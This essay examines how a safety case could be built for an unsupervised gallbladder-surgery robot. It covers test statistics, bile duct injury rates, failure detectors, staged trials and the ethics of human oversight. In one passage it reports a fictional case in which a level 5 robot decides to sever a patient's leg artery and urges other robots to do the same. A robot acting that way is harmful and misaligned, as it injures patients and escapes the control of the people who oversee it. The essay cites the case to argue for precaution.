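A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions, evidence such as test results, and an argument connecting the two. Suppose a network that recognises ducts was correct on 9,990 of 10,000 test images. To show from this that the robot is safe, the manufacturer has to argue that the test images resemble those the camera will capture in future patients, and that something would stop the robot from cutting if the network made an error like the ten it made in testing.

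*A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025) reports that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case that covers the system's whole life. The paper also describes Koopman and Widen's proposal to treat safety as a set of constraints, of which a sufficiently low risk is only one. This approach suits surgery well, because a robot that injured fewer patients than surgeons do would still break a constraint if it sometimes operated on people who had refused.

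The University of York has published two methods for building such cases. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) covers a single machine-learned part, such as the network that recognises ducts. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) covers the whole machine in its surroundings. Under SACE, engineers must show that the system is safe in the conditions they designed it for and remains safe if it strays outside them.

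SACE assumes that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". Its guidance notes that the people who judge a risk acceptable are often not the people who bear it, as when car engineers decide for passengers and other road users. Engineers and officials would similarly decide for the robot's patients.

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those preparing it already assumed the aircraft was safe. A manufacturer's safety case for a surgical robot would therefore need reviewers who gain nothing from its approval and actively look for flaws in it.

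### A safety case for the gallbladder robot

The main claim might be that one version of the software can safely remove inflamed gallbladders without a clinician. The claim would cover only adults who have had no earlier surgery on the liver or bile ducts, at hospitals with a surgeon on call. "Safely" would need a numerical limit, such as major bile duct injuries in fewer than 0.3% of operations, and constraints, such as never operating on a patient who has refused. Four narrower claims would support the main claim.

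| Claim | Argument | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: the gallbladder is diseased and explains the pain | The robot starts from the patient's complaint and rules out other causes | Results for patients with many causes of pain, including ulcers, at hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Choice: surgery suits the patient and she wants it | The robot explains the alternatives, and a refusal or a serious doubt cancels the operation | Pairs of test records that differ in one fact, and interviews with patients afterwards |
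| Execution: the robot cuts only the cystic duct and cystic artery | It obtains the critical view of safety, and a separate check has to agree before each cut | Tests on scarred and abnormal anatomy, and injury rates from supervised operations |
| The unexpected: the robot recognises trouble and responds safely | Monitors detect the problem, and a safe response exists at every stage | Tests with bleeding, a dirty lens and lost power, and practice in handing over to a surgeon |

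All four claims have to hold. A robot that never cut the wrong duct but misdiagnosed 2% of the patients it operated on would remove 20 gallbladders for the wrong reason in every 1,000 operations. A robot with a bile duct injury rate of 0.3% would injure three bile ducts in the same number of operations. A manufacturer that tested only the cutting could miss the more common error.

AMLAS gives engineers six stages for a part such as the duct-recognition network:

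1. They work out how its mistakes could harm a patient.
2. They turn the danger into a requirement that they can measure. In an example about cars, "identify pedestrians" becomes a rule that the box drawn around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that fits. For the robot, the rule might limit how far the outline of the cystic duct may stray onto the main channel.
3. They collect data that cover the requirement, including rare anatomy.
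4. They train the network and record why they chose that design.
5. They verify it on data kept out of the training.
6. They install it in the robot and test the two together.

A failure at any stage can send them back to an earlier one. The process produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to an emergency brake that detects pedestrians. The gallbladder robot would have several learned parts, and each would need its own set of evidence.

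In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues also tell engineers to account for anyone who checks the machine's output. In their cancer-screening example, the acceptable error rate depends partly on how much checking there is. Removing the surgeon would therefore make the requirements stricter even if the software stayed the same, and evidence that was good enough for a supervised robot might not be enough for an unsupervised one.

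### What designers mean and what they can specify

Engineers can test a robot only against requirements that somebody has written down. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what designers intend and what they specify the "semantic gap", and gives three causes, all of which would apply to an unsupervised surgical robot. The robot's surroundings are too varied to describe completely, the robot itself is hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that used to rely on human judgement.

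One example is AI Clinician, a program that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses 48 variables from a patient's electronic record to assign her to one of 750 states, then recommends the treatment it predicts will lead to a better state. But the record leaves out some of what a doctor can see, so the program may recommend more fluid for a patient who already has too much in her body. Its designers could specify only how it should respond to the record, although they intended it to treat the patient.

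A doctor can ignore AI Clinician's advice, but if an unsupervised robot misses a reason not to operate, nobody else will catch the error. The error may also be missing from the safety evidence. If the robot can't represent a patient's fear, for example, it can't record that it overlooked it. Its log would show a routine operation, and a hospital that relied on such logs would count the operation as a success even if the patient would have declined it. To find these cases, someone would have to ask patients, perhaps a month later, whether they had understood before surgery that they could wait.

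Burton and colleagues report that engineers currently narrow the semantic gap mostly by restricting what a system does, for instance by keeping driverless cars to mapped parts of a city. The surgical equivalent is a set of limits on when the robot may be used, which can be more awkward than a list of diseases. The SACE guidance mentions a tumour-detection system that is usable only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because of gaps in its training data. A surgeon who can treat patients aged 45 and 65 can also treat one aged 55, but nobody should assume the same of the program.

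### Why a surgeon's record does not transfer

Licensing examiners trust a candidate surgeon to cope with a fogged lens or a mislabelled scan without testing her on either, because people who have learned to operate have many other abilities in common.

This trust matters more than a surgeon's own results. Suppose a surgeon has removed 500 gallbladders without injuring a bile duct. By the usual statistical standard, her record is compatible with an injury rate of up to 0.6%, which is higher than most published rates. Very few surgeons could prove from their own results that they are as safe as their colleagues. A robot with the same 500 successes would deserve less confidence, because the rest of what examiners know about human surgeons doesn't apply to it.

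Ordinary measures of surgical skill don't help much either. Nagy and Haidegger explain that researchers validate these measures by comparing them with a surgeon's years of practice, number of operations, or rating by an expert. Years of practice don't apply to a robot. Smooth movement may go with skill in people, but a robot can move smoothly towards the wrong duct. In principle, researchers could find new measures by studying a large population of autonomous robots, but no such population exists.

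Robots have one statistical advantage over surgeons, because results from identical robots can be combined as if they came from a single surgeon. If 100 hospitals each perform ten operations with the same model and software, the manufacturer has 1,000 results for that software. Combining them is only valid if the hospitals have similar cameras, instruments and patients.

### How often surgeons injure the bile duct

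To judge the robot's injury rate, a regulator needs to know the rate for surgeons. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) reports rates between 0.08% and 0.3% in large studies of keyhole gallbladder removal.

Much of the variation in injury rates comes from differences between patients. In *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the rate of bile duct injury in ordinary keyhole surgery was 0.15% for low-risk patients and 0.33% for high-risk ones. A robot that operated only on low-risk patients and injured 0.2% of them would look slightly better than the study's overall average of 0.23%, but it would be doing worse than surgeons did with low-risk patients.

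Data on surgeon-controlled robots show that a trial counting only overall complications could miss a large difference in one of the worst injuries. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* covers more than a million patients. Within a year, 0.7% of those who had robot-assisted surgery needed an operation to repair the bile duct, compared with 0.2% after ordinary keyhole surgery. The share with any complication within 30 days was almost the same, at 20.5% and 20.6%.

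Inexperience may explain much of the difference. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* found that 87% of the surgeons had performed fewer than ten of these operations with a robot, and estimated that they would need 300 to 450 to match the injury rate of ordinary keyhole surgery. The review *Robotic Cholecystectomy* reports major injury rates of 0.0% to 0.1% among experienced operators, and cites a 2025 analysis of over a million non-elective operations that found no significant difference between the two methods. A fair comparison for an unsupervised robot would therefore be with surgeons using the method they know best, because an injury rate of 0.5% might look like an improvement when compared with that of beginners using a da Vinci robot.

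### How many operations would be enough?

Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each operation, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n operations without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect record leaves reasonably possible, statisticians often set this chance to 5% and solve for p, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the 95% upper bound.

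| Operations without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 102 | 2.9% |
| 998 | 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Even after eight successes, SRT-H could therefore fail on almost a third of gallbladders. Counting its 136 tasks separately doesn't lower that figure. If the tasks were equally difficult and independent, the upper bound would be 2.2% per task, but a robot with that failure rate would still fail at least one task in 31% of its 17-task sequences. The second row matches the size of Monogram's knee study in India, which had 102 patients. Even if none of them suffered a particular complication, its true rate could be nearly 3%.

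To show an injury rate below 0.3%, a manufacturer would need 998 operations without an injury. But a robot with a true rate of 0.1%, about what surgeons achieve in planned operations, would have only a 37% chance of passing this test. A test that allowed one injury would need 1,580 operations to support the same conclusion.

Comparing the robot with surgeons takes many more patients. If the surgeons' rate were 0.3% and the robot's were 0.6%, a trial would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of finding one when none exists. A hospital that removed 500 gallbladders a year would take 31 years to treat the 15,600 patients. If the rates were 0.1% and 0.2%, each group would need about 23,500 patients.

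Engineers can get some evidence faster by testing the parts of an operation separately. If an operation has 17 independent steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, all of them will succeed in only 84% of operations. If any failed step caused an injury, each step could fail only about once in 5,700 attempts for the whole operation to meet an injury limit of 0.3%. In practice the robot would recover from most failures, so each step could fail more often, but the manufacturer would have to show how often the robot recovers.

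These calculations also hold only if future patients resemble those in the test. Results from 998 patients with clear anatomy are almost no help in predicting how the robot would perform on a patient whose ducts have fused with scar tissue.

### Recognising an unfamiliar patient

Operating limits protect patients only if someone notices when a patient falls outside them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish the conditions engineers have approved from those the network has learned to handle. Their example is a program that reads traffic signs for cars sold in Europe. It may fail on a Chinese sign, which is outside the approved conditions, or on a European sign so rare that it hardly appears in the training images. It may also fail on a sign that was well represented in those images, because training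 left a gap in the model.

A hospital can often screen out patients who are outside the limits, for instance by checking whether they have had bile duct surgery. Screening for a rare duct that no scan has shown is harder. The gap in the model is even harder to detect because nothing about the patient is unusual, so any warning has to come from tests of the network or from a monitor that works differently.

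Recognising the boundary takes time, and sensors are imperfect. The SACE guidance suggests that a system may have to use an indirect measure, as when a car judges heavy rain by its wiper setting. A surgical robot might treat a long attempt to expose the ducts as a sign of scarring. Engineers should set the threshold for such a measure early enough that the robot still has a safe way out. They also have to keep the robot from switching rapidly between "inside" and "outside" when a measurement hovers near the threshold.

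Hodge and colleagues use a scale for cars on which full autonomy means having no operating limits. A surgical robot could work unsupervised but only on a narrow group of patients, and its makers would then have a much better chance of showing that it was safe for those patients.

### Detecting failures during the operation

An operation can go wrong even when the patient is similar to those the robot has seen before. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes two kinds of failure to watch for. A robot's movements may conflict from one moment to the next, or they may be consistent but make no progress. A robot that clipped the common bile duct by mistake could show neither problem, because it could move steadily and complete each step on time.

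*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that learns what normal operation looks like, so it needs no examples of failure. The detector learns which camera images normally follow a short series of earlier images and the movements the robot has been told to make. It raises an alarm if the next image is too improbable. The researchers set the alarm threshold at the highest improbability score from 19 successful runs. If later successful runs are similar, this limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% per run.

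The researchers used a research version of the da Vinci to retract imitation tissue and insert a shunt (a small tube), and simulated two other tasks. The test included 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones. With a camera near the instrument's tip, the detector caught 306 of the failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in two of the successful runs (2.5%). With a fixed camera, it caught only 46.2% of the failures. The detector also did far better than the others the researchers tried. One that measured the robot's uncertainty by comparing three copies of its policy caught 32.2% of the failures, so a robot may fail even when its measured uncertainty is low.

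The detector caught 98.7% of the failures that the researchers caused on purpose, but only 87.8% of those that occurred naturally. This difference could decide whether the robot is acceptable. If the robot would otherwise make a dangerous mistake in 5% of operations, a detector that prevented 95.6% of these mistakes would reduce the rate to 0.22%, similar to that of surgeons, while one that prevented 87.8% would reduce it to only 0.61%.

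An alarm also has to come in time. The average delay was 0.98 seconds, but 3.44 seconds when objects had started in unfamiliar positions. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) limits a robot removing part of a kidney to a cutting speed of 2 millimetres per second, so that a supervisor has about three seconds to react before the robot crosses a 6-millimetre margin. At that speed, a delay of 0.98 seconds allows about 2 millimetres of cutting, and a delay of 3.44 seconds allows almost 7 millimetres, which is more than the margin. Scissors can sever a duct in much less than a second, so the check would have to happen before they close.

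As with diagnosis, an unsupervised robot would have nobody to check its false alarms. If each of 17 tasks had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, and the alarms were independent, about 35% of operations would have at least one. Huang and colleagues' detector raises an alarm but does not recover from the failure. They also used synthetic tissue and recordings from a single operator, so the detector may do worse in living patients.

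### Independent checks and safety limits

A second detector helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two detectors that each miss 5% of dangerous errors together miss 0.25% if their mistakes are independent, but 5% if they always miss the same ones. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the detector and the robot's policy used the same pretrained network to process images. If that network couldn't tell two ducts apart, both might make the same mistake. A better check before cutting would use a different kind of evidence, such as an X-ray of the bile ducts taken during the operation after injecting dye.

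Engineers can also limit a robot's movements directly, so that some protection remains if the detectors fail. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) combines a detector for unfamiliar situations with a filter that keeps the robot's movements within an ellipsoid. If Dx, Dy and Dz are its distances from the centre in three directions, and a, b and c are the lengths of the semi-axes, the filter calculates

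h = 1 − (Dx²/a² + Dy²/b² + Dz²/c²).

The value of h is positive inside the ellipsoid, zero on its surface, and negative outside it. The filter changes any command that would make h negative. This can, for example, stop the robot from pulling a needle hard enough to tear tissue.

Such a limit has to work gradually. Abrupt constraints can cause unintended movements that damage tissue, according to *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025), which describes simulation tests of a similar method for removing growths from the lining of the gut.

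The mathematics guarantees only that the robot will stay inside the region defined as safe, provided its motors follow the corrected commands. If the robot mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and draws the safe region around it, the filter will keep the scissors at the wrong duct.

### When stopping is not safe

A driverless car in difficulty can often pull over. Burton and colleagues point out that if the car has no backup driver, its designers also have to specify what it should do when it can't reach a completely safe state. Surgeons face this problem all the time, because they can't simply leave a patient with an open abdomen or a bleeding artery.

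The SACE guidance calls for a "minimum risk strategy", meaning a plan for reducing danger when the system leaves its limits. A satellite that loses contact with Earth, for example, can turn its solar panels towards the sun and wait. For the gallbladder robot, the plan would have to change during the operation:

- Before the first incision, it can cancel.
- Once its instruments are inside but before it has cut anything important, it can withdraw them and close the small openings.
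- After it has freed part of the gallbladder, it may need to remove only part of the organ, or leave a drain until a surgeon can finish.
- If an artery is bleeding, it has to control the bleeding before it does anything else.

The manufacturer would have to test each of these surgical skills as thoroughly as the normal operation. Nagy and Haidegger place stopping acute bleeding in their most difficult class of surgical task, because it requires anatomical knowledge and the ability to predict what will happen next. A robot might therefore need its most advanced abilities when its ordinary ones had already failed.

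The kidney robot relies on people for its emergency stops. An assistant can disable the arms, which then hold the instruments still, or unplug the tool that cuts with an electric current. A supervisor can also halt the robot from a computer. These stops make sense when a surgeon is ready to take over. Without one, the instruments would stay in place and any bleeding would continue.

A surgeon on call might help, but handing over takes time. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, mentions that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over an autonomous car. A surgeon called from another room would also have to reach the patient and find out what the robot had already clipped. If this took ten minutes, a patient losing 100 millilitres of blood a minute would lose a litre. The surgeon might also be out of practice, since the robot would do the routine operations and call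 for help only with the worst ones.

A hospital on a remote island has the strongest reason to use an unsupervised robot, but it has no surgeon to call for help. Its robot would have to finish every operation it started or keep the patient stable until she reached another hospital. The hospital should therefore accept only the patients least likely to need a surgeon's help, so it may still have to send difficult cases elsewhere.

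### Removing supervision in stages

Yang and colleagues, who would keep a supervisor throughout, add that a robot run by a remote specialist should pause if it detects a fault, and that local staff should know when to intervene. A manufacturer that wanted to remove the supervisor could extend their step-by-step approach in six stages:

1. In simulation, engineers test thousands of operations with rare anatomy, bleeding and broken equipment. This finds faults cheaply, but realistic pictures are not enough. Huang and colleagues note that surgical video models may still get cause and effect wrong.
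2. On organs outside the body, the robot does its own dissection, including on the kinds of abnormal anatomy missing from SRT-H's training data.
3. In live animals under anaesthesia, it copes with breathing, flowing blood and deliberately caused emergencies.
4. In silent trials on patients, a surgeon operates as usual while the robot records what it would have done.
5. In supervised operations, a surgeon first approves every irreversible step and later only watches, ready to intervene.
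6. The robot works without supervision on a narrow group of patients, with a surgeon nearby. The hospital widens the group only as results accumulate.

Silent trials put no patient at risk from the robot, but they become less informative once the robot disagrees with the surgeon. If it would have cut further to the left than the surgeon did, nobody can be sure what would have happened next. Burton and colleagues describe the same difficulty with AI Clinician, whose developers compared its recommendations with what doctors had actually done. To find out whether its advice works, doctors would have to follow it, which may be dangerous.

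Supervised operations raise a different problem, because their results reflect the work of both the robot and the surgeon. Suppose surgeons step in during 20 of 1,000 operations and no bile duct is injured. The injury rate is zero, but without the surgeons it might have been as high as 2%. The manufacturer should therefore count every intervention as a failure unless it can show that the patient would have been safe without the surgeon's help. To support a limit of 0.3%, it would need 998 consecutive supervised operations in which the surgeon never needed to step in. Watching for that long without having to act is dull, and people do it badly, so other surgeons should also review the recordings for mistakes the supervisor missed.

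Before the trial begins, while nobody has bad results to explain away, the manufacturer and the hospitals should agree on rules for stopping it. A rule based only on the number of injuries would be slow to detect an unsafe robot. If they agreed to stop after seven bile duct injuries in 1,000 operations, a robot with an acceptable injury rate of 0.3% would have about a 3% chance of being stopped, but one with double that rate would have only about a 39% chance. They should therefore also stop after a rise in near misses and alarms, or after a single injury of a kind that a competent surgeon would have avoided, since every copy of the robot may have the same fault.

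To apply these rules, hospitals would need a video of each operation and a log of the software version, the sensor readings, every alarm, and any alternative that the robot rejected. Staff should also follow patients for at least a year, because some bile duct injuries become obvious only later. SACE covers only the work before a system goes into use, so the manufacturer would need another process to correct the safety case with these results. Burton and colleagues suggest updating the case continuously with data collected while the system is in use.

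Software updates make this harder, because the old version's results may not apply to the new one. If hospitals performed 500 operations a month and the manufacturer changed the software every month, no version would reach 998 operations. The manufacturer could group its updates and run each new version through every earlier test and some new ones that its developers had never seen. If an update affected how the robot recognised ducts or decided when to stop, a surgeon should go back to watching until the new version had enough results of its own.

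## If the robot had better results than surgeons, would it be right to use it?

Suppose trials show that the robot injures fewer patients than surgeons do. Patuzzo and colleagues already expect a robot surgeon with AI to be "arguably superior" to a human one and therefore the more desirable choice. They argue mostly from the general strengths of computers, such as speed and consistency, which is weak support for a claim about surgery. Good trial results would make their conclusion much harder to reject. But even then, a hospital could have reasons to keep a surgeon in the room or to let patients refuse the robot.

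### What fewer injuries would be worth

If surgeons caused a major bile duct injury in 0.3% of operations and the robot in 0.1%, using the robot would spare 200 patients that injury in every 100,000 operations. If the robot's rate were 0.2%, it would spare 100.

No individual surgeon would notice a difference this small, but using surgeons instead of the robot would lead to 200 more serious injuries for every 100,000 operations. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery* (Rudzicz and Saqur, 2020) asks about the ethical risks of *not* using AI, which people discuss much less often than the risks of using it.

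Switching to the robot lowers a patient's risk by only 0.2 percentage points, or one injury in 500 operations, and may not lower it at all if her surgeon is better than average. The 200 injuries avoided are also a net figure. The robot might spare 290 of the 300 patients whom surgeons would have injured, but injure 90 others whom surgeons would have treated safely. Those 90 could fairly complain that a surgeon would have recognised the duct. But nobody knows before the operation who they will be, and a typical patient's risk is lower with the robot. That seems enough to justify offering the robot, but not forcing it on someone who would accept slightly more risk to have a surgeon.

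Many people have no surgeon to compare the robot with. Patients go without an estimated 160 million operations they need each year, up from 143 million in 2015, according to a 2025 paper in *The Lancet* reported by Wits University. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Study reveals crisis in access to surgical care*, only 26% of low- and middle-income countries are on track to give everyone access to essential surgery within two hours, and none performs the recommended 5,000 procedures a year per 100,000 people. These estimates are rough because, according to BJS Academy, fewer than half of the world's countries have ever published a figure for timely access.

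The robot wouldn't need to be better than a surgeon to be worth using on patients who would otherwise go untreated. Suppose a disease kills or disables 5% of untreated patients, while the operation kills or disables 1% when the robot does it and 0.3% when a good surgeon does. For every 100,000 patients without a surgeon, the robot would spare 4,000 from death or disability. A rule that no robot may operate until it matches a good surgeon would protect patients who have one but leave the rest untreated.

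But besides a surgeon, these patients also lack an anaesthetist, sterile instruments, reliable electricity and a bed. The University of Birmingham's *Millions denied life-saving surgery as global targets missed* reports that 50 million patients a year have complications after surgery, most often infected wounds. A robot that identifies ducts correctly won't prevent infections caused by a dirty ward. A health ministry would also have to consider what else it could do with the money. Using the robot may be right for someone who needs an operation this week, but it may still be a poor substitute for training surgeons over the next 20 years.

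### The case for keeping a surgeon in the loop

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, argue that for now a surgeon must always be able to intervene. Jones is a paediatric surgeon and Bramstedt is head of bioethics at the drug company Roche. They call their proposal HOT-Bot, for humane, oversight and transparency. Humane covers safety, privacy, fairness and the patient's welfare. Oversight means the surgeon can override or stop the robot at any time and remains accountable for the operation. Transparency means product labels and consent forms disclose the AI and its limits.

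They support the proposal with two fictional cases. In one, a level 4 robot called Jasmine operates while the surgeon is out of the loop, and misses a treatable cancer next to where it is working. Six months later the patient has weight loss, pain and bleeding, and the tumour is much larger. Nobody had told her that an AI-assisted robot would operate on her. In the other, a level 5 robot called Jim is repairing a hernia while connected to the internet. It decides to cut the main artery and vein to the patient's leg, and encourages other robots around the world to do the same. More than 50,000 patients are at risk.

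Jones and Bramstedt appeal to the precautionary principle, which they summarise as "better safe than sorry". On this principle, people should act before harm occurs, as radiology departments do when they keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable. By the same reasoning, a surgeon should be there to stop the robot if it fails.

A surgeon might have missed the tumour too, so Jasmine's case does not settle the question by itself. If robots missed fewer tumours than surgeons overall, one missed tumour would be no better an argument against them than one severed duct. But a trial that counted only duct injuries would not have recorded the mistake in Jasmine's case, so "better results" has to cover what the robot misses as well as the injuries it causes.

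Jones and Bramstedt also consider a robot that finds the tumour but can't determine whether to remove, report or ignore it. They want it to tell its human partner that it is uncertain. An unsupervised robot has no partner, but it could photograph the tumour, finish the planned operation and alert a doctor afterwards. Surgeons often do much the same, because the patient has not agreed to have anything else removed.

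The case of Jim is more troubling because it involves a failure that hits many patients at once. A hacker could cause such a failure, and so could a faulty update, with no malice involved. Suppose robots performed 18 million operations a year, about 50,000 a day, and spared 36,000 patients a year at the rates above. A failure that injured 50,000 patients in one day would cancel out nearly 17 months of that benefit. If a severed leg artery counts as ten times as bad as a severed bile duct, it would cancel out almost 14 years. At that weighting, the robots would do more harm than good on average if the chance of such a failure were above about 7% a year. Even after ten years without one, the yearly chance could plausibly be as high as 26%, by the same method that gives an upper bound on injury rates.

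So a good average from trials does not remove the worry about Jim, and precaution is reasonable. A surgeon in each room probably couldn't stop the cut, but she could clamp the artery and perhaps save the leg. Hospitals could also prevent the failure from spreading by disconnecting robots from the internet during operations and trying each update in a few places first. These measures don't need a surgeon and, unlike her, might prevent the first cut.

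The precautionary argument gets weaker against Jasmine's sort of mistake as evidence accumulates. Holding back the robot also harms some patients, and once trials have shown that it makes fewer ordinary mistakes than surgeons, "better safe than sorry" may favour using it.

### Someone who answers to the patient

Even a robot that never hurt anyone would take something away from patients. Rudzicz and Saqur describe surgery as a surrender in which the patient expects the surgical team to rescue her if necessary. She may expect a human rescuer to care what happens to her and so act urgently. Rudzicz and Saqur think this expectation could "begin to crumble" as automation takes over. Patients also want access to the team after surgery, which Rudzicz and Saqur call presence.

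A hospital could provide a human presence without a surgeon at the operating table by appointing someone to meet the patient beforehand, visit her afterwards, explain what happened and arrange treatment for any injury. Without the power to suspend the robot, this person would only be a target for complaints. Rudzicz and Saqur add that being available may matter more to patients than charm or empathy, and a hospital that saved surgeons' time could use some of it to make someone available.

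A surgeon's promise to save the patient if she starts to bleed is harder to replace, because the hospital's representative can't make it. But that promise is worth less than it seems if the robot rescues more patients than surgeons do. Some people will still want to be treated by someone who cares whether they live. That is sensible, and it is a reason to keep surgeons available to those who ask for one.

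### Surgeons who have stopped operating

A surgeon called to help a failing robot may be out of practice. Patuzzo and colleagues warn that handing medical work to machines gives practitioners fewer chances to develop their skills.

Some evidence for this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop. But these doctors were still doing the examinations themselves, and a surgeon replaced by a robot would lose much more practice.

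Suppose a hospital removes 500 gallbladders a year and its robot needs help with 2% of them. If five surgeons share the work on call, each will do only two of these operations a year.

The obvious way to preserve surgeons' skills is to reserve some operations for them. In *How Should Surgeons Consider Emerging Innovations in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics?*, Chappell and Teven (2023) say that trainees must keep learning to operate by hand, and recommend that a surgeon who is comfortable only with the AI-assisted method have a colleague on standby who can do open surgery. If surgeons kept 10% of 100,000 gallbladder operations, they would injure 20 more patients than the robot would have. That would be worthwhile if their skill prevented more than 20 injuries in the other 90,000 operations. It would be wrong to assign patients to a surgeon without telling them, but hospitals probably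 wouldn't have to, since plenty of people would choose a surgeon.

### When control gets in the way of treatment

A surgeon's control may sometimes be bad for the patient, even when she is available and skilled. In *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) describe a possible tension between the doctor's duty to do what is best for the patient and the need to keep meaningful human control, in which a robot follows human reasons and somebody who understands it can answer for it. They connect this tension with emergency surgery and microsurgery, where there is pressure for more autonomy.

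In an emergency, a patient losing 10 millilitres of blood a second loses another 300 if the robot waits 30 seconds for approval. In microsurgery, a robot might join vessels so small that the surgeon couldn't match its work. She could stop the robot, but her right to take over would be of little use to the patient.

A surgeon can resolve some of this tension by making some decisions before the operation. For example, she could authorise the robot to clamp any bleeding artery without asking. She would no longer decide on each clamp, but she would have set the rule the robot follows, and she could still watch everything else. In microsurgery, she could choose the vessels and check the result, while leaving the stitching to the robot.

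Neither example justifies removing the surgeon from an entire ordinary gallbladder operation. Waiting a minute before the robot clips a duct usually doesn't harm the patient. So if a surgeon is available, the argument for leaving her out must be that she costs too much or makes the results worse.

### Does a supervisor who rarely acts add safety?

A surgeon supervising the robot might make the results worse, or at least no better. If the robot was about to injure a duct in one operation out of 1,000, a surgeon who supervised 200 a year would see this about once every five years.

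People are often bad at watching reliable machines. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, volunteers monitored an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. After about 20 minutes, those whose system had been consistently reliable missed many more of its failures than those whose system had varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, volunteers did it very well. This suggests that a surgeon watching one robot may be far more useful than one watching several. But the sessions were short and failures were much more common than one in 1,000, so we can't tell from the experiment how alert a surgeon would be after five years without a failure.

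In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Even experts often followed bad advice, and a surgeon who sees a robot approach the wrong duct may well trust it too.

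Rudzicz and Saqur note that a rule requiring human monitoring is based on the assumption that monitoring does not itself cause errors. Suppose the robot, left alone, would injure 100 patients in 100,000, and supervisors would prevent 40 of those injuries. If the supervisors also took over needlessly in 1% of the other operations and injured 5% of those patients, they would cause about 50 new injuries, and patients would be safer without them. If they took over needlessly in only 0.2% of operations, they would cause about ten injuries, and supervision would be well worth having. To know whether supervision helps, researchers would have to measure both how many injuries it prevents and how many it causes.

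A surgeon who makes more mistakes than a robot can still catch some of the robot's, if hers are different. For example, she would recognise a duct in plain view that the robot had misread because of a reflection. Patuzzo and colleagues think that if robots proved statistically better than surgeons at handling complications, keeping surgeons on standby would meet an emotional need more than a rational one, but that doesn't follow from the robots' better results.

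Hospitals could make better use of her by giving her a specific job. Before the robot clips anything, she could label the cystic duct on the camera image without seeing the robot's own label, and the robot would proceed only if the two labels matched. She would then have something to do in every operation, and the robot's label couldn't influence her.

### Would patients agree to it?

Most surveys have asked about robots that work with a surgeon. Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 surgical patients in Tennessee for *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*. Of these patients, 56% were quite or extremely willing to have a semi-autonomous operation, but only 14% were as willing if the robot controlled decisions that could leave them disabled. One woman said she would ride in a driverless car but wanted a human to make the final decision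 in surgery.

In *Robot-assisted surgery and artificial intelligence-based tumour diagnostics*, Hölgyesi, Zrubka and colleagues (2024) asked 1,400 Hungarians aged 40 and over to imagine needing a new hip. Given a choice between a surgeon and an equally safe robot that did some stages by itself while a doctor stood ready to take over, 54.4% chose the robot. But when the same people imagined a scan showing a possible tumour, only 33.6% wanted AI rather than a radiologist to interpret it, and an unsupervised robot would have to interpret scans as well as operate.

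Support is lower in some other surveys. *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery* (Becker's ASC) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 adults, 40% of whom would want an AI-driven robot used in their own operation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a study of 264 visitors to an American state fair, 55% of whom were uncomfortable with automated robotic surgery. *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (Shen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 online survey of 1,221 Americans, who viewed fully autonomous robots less favourably than semi-autonomous or surgeon-controlled ones.

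Familiarity with AI may not make people more willing to let it make decisions. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022 and a similar number in mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Across several kinds of decision, none of them surgical, the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%.

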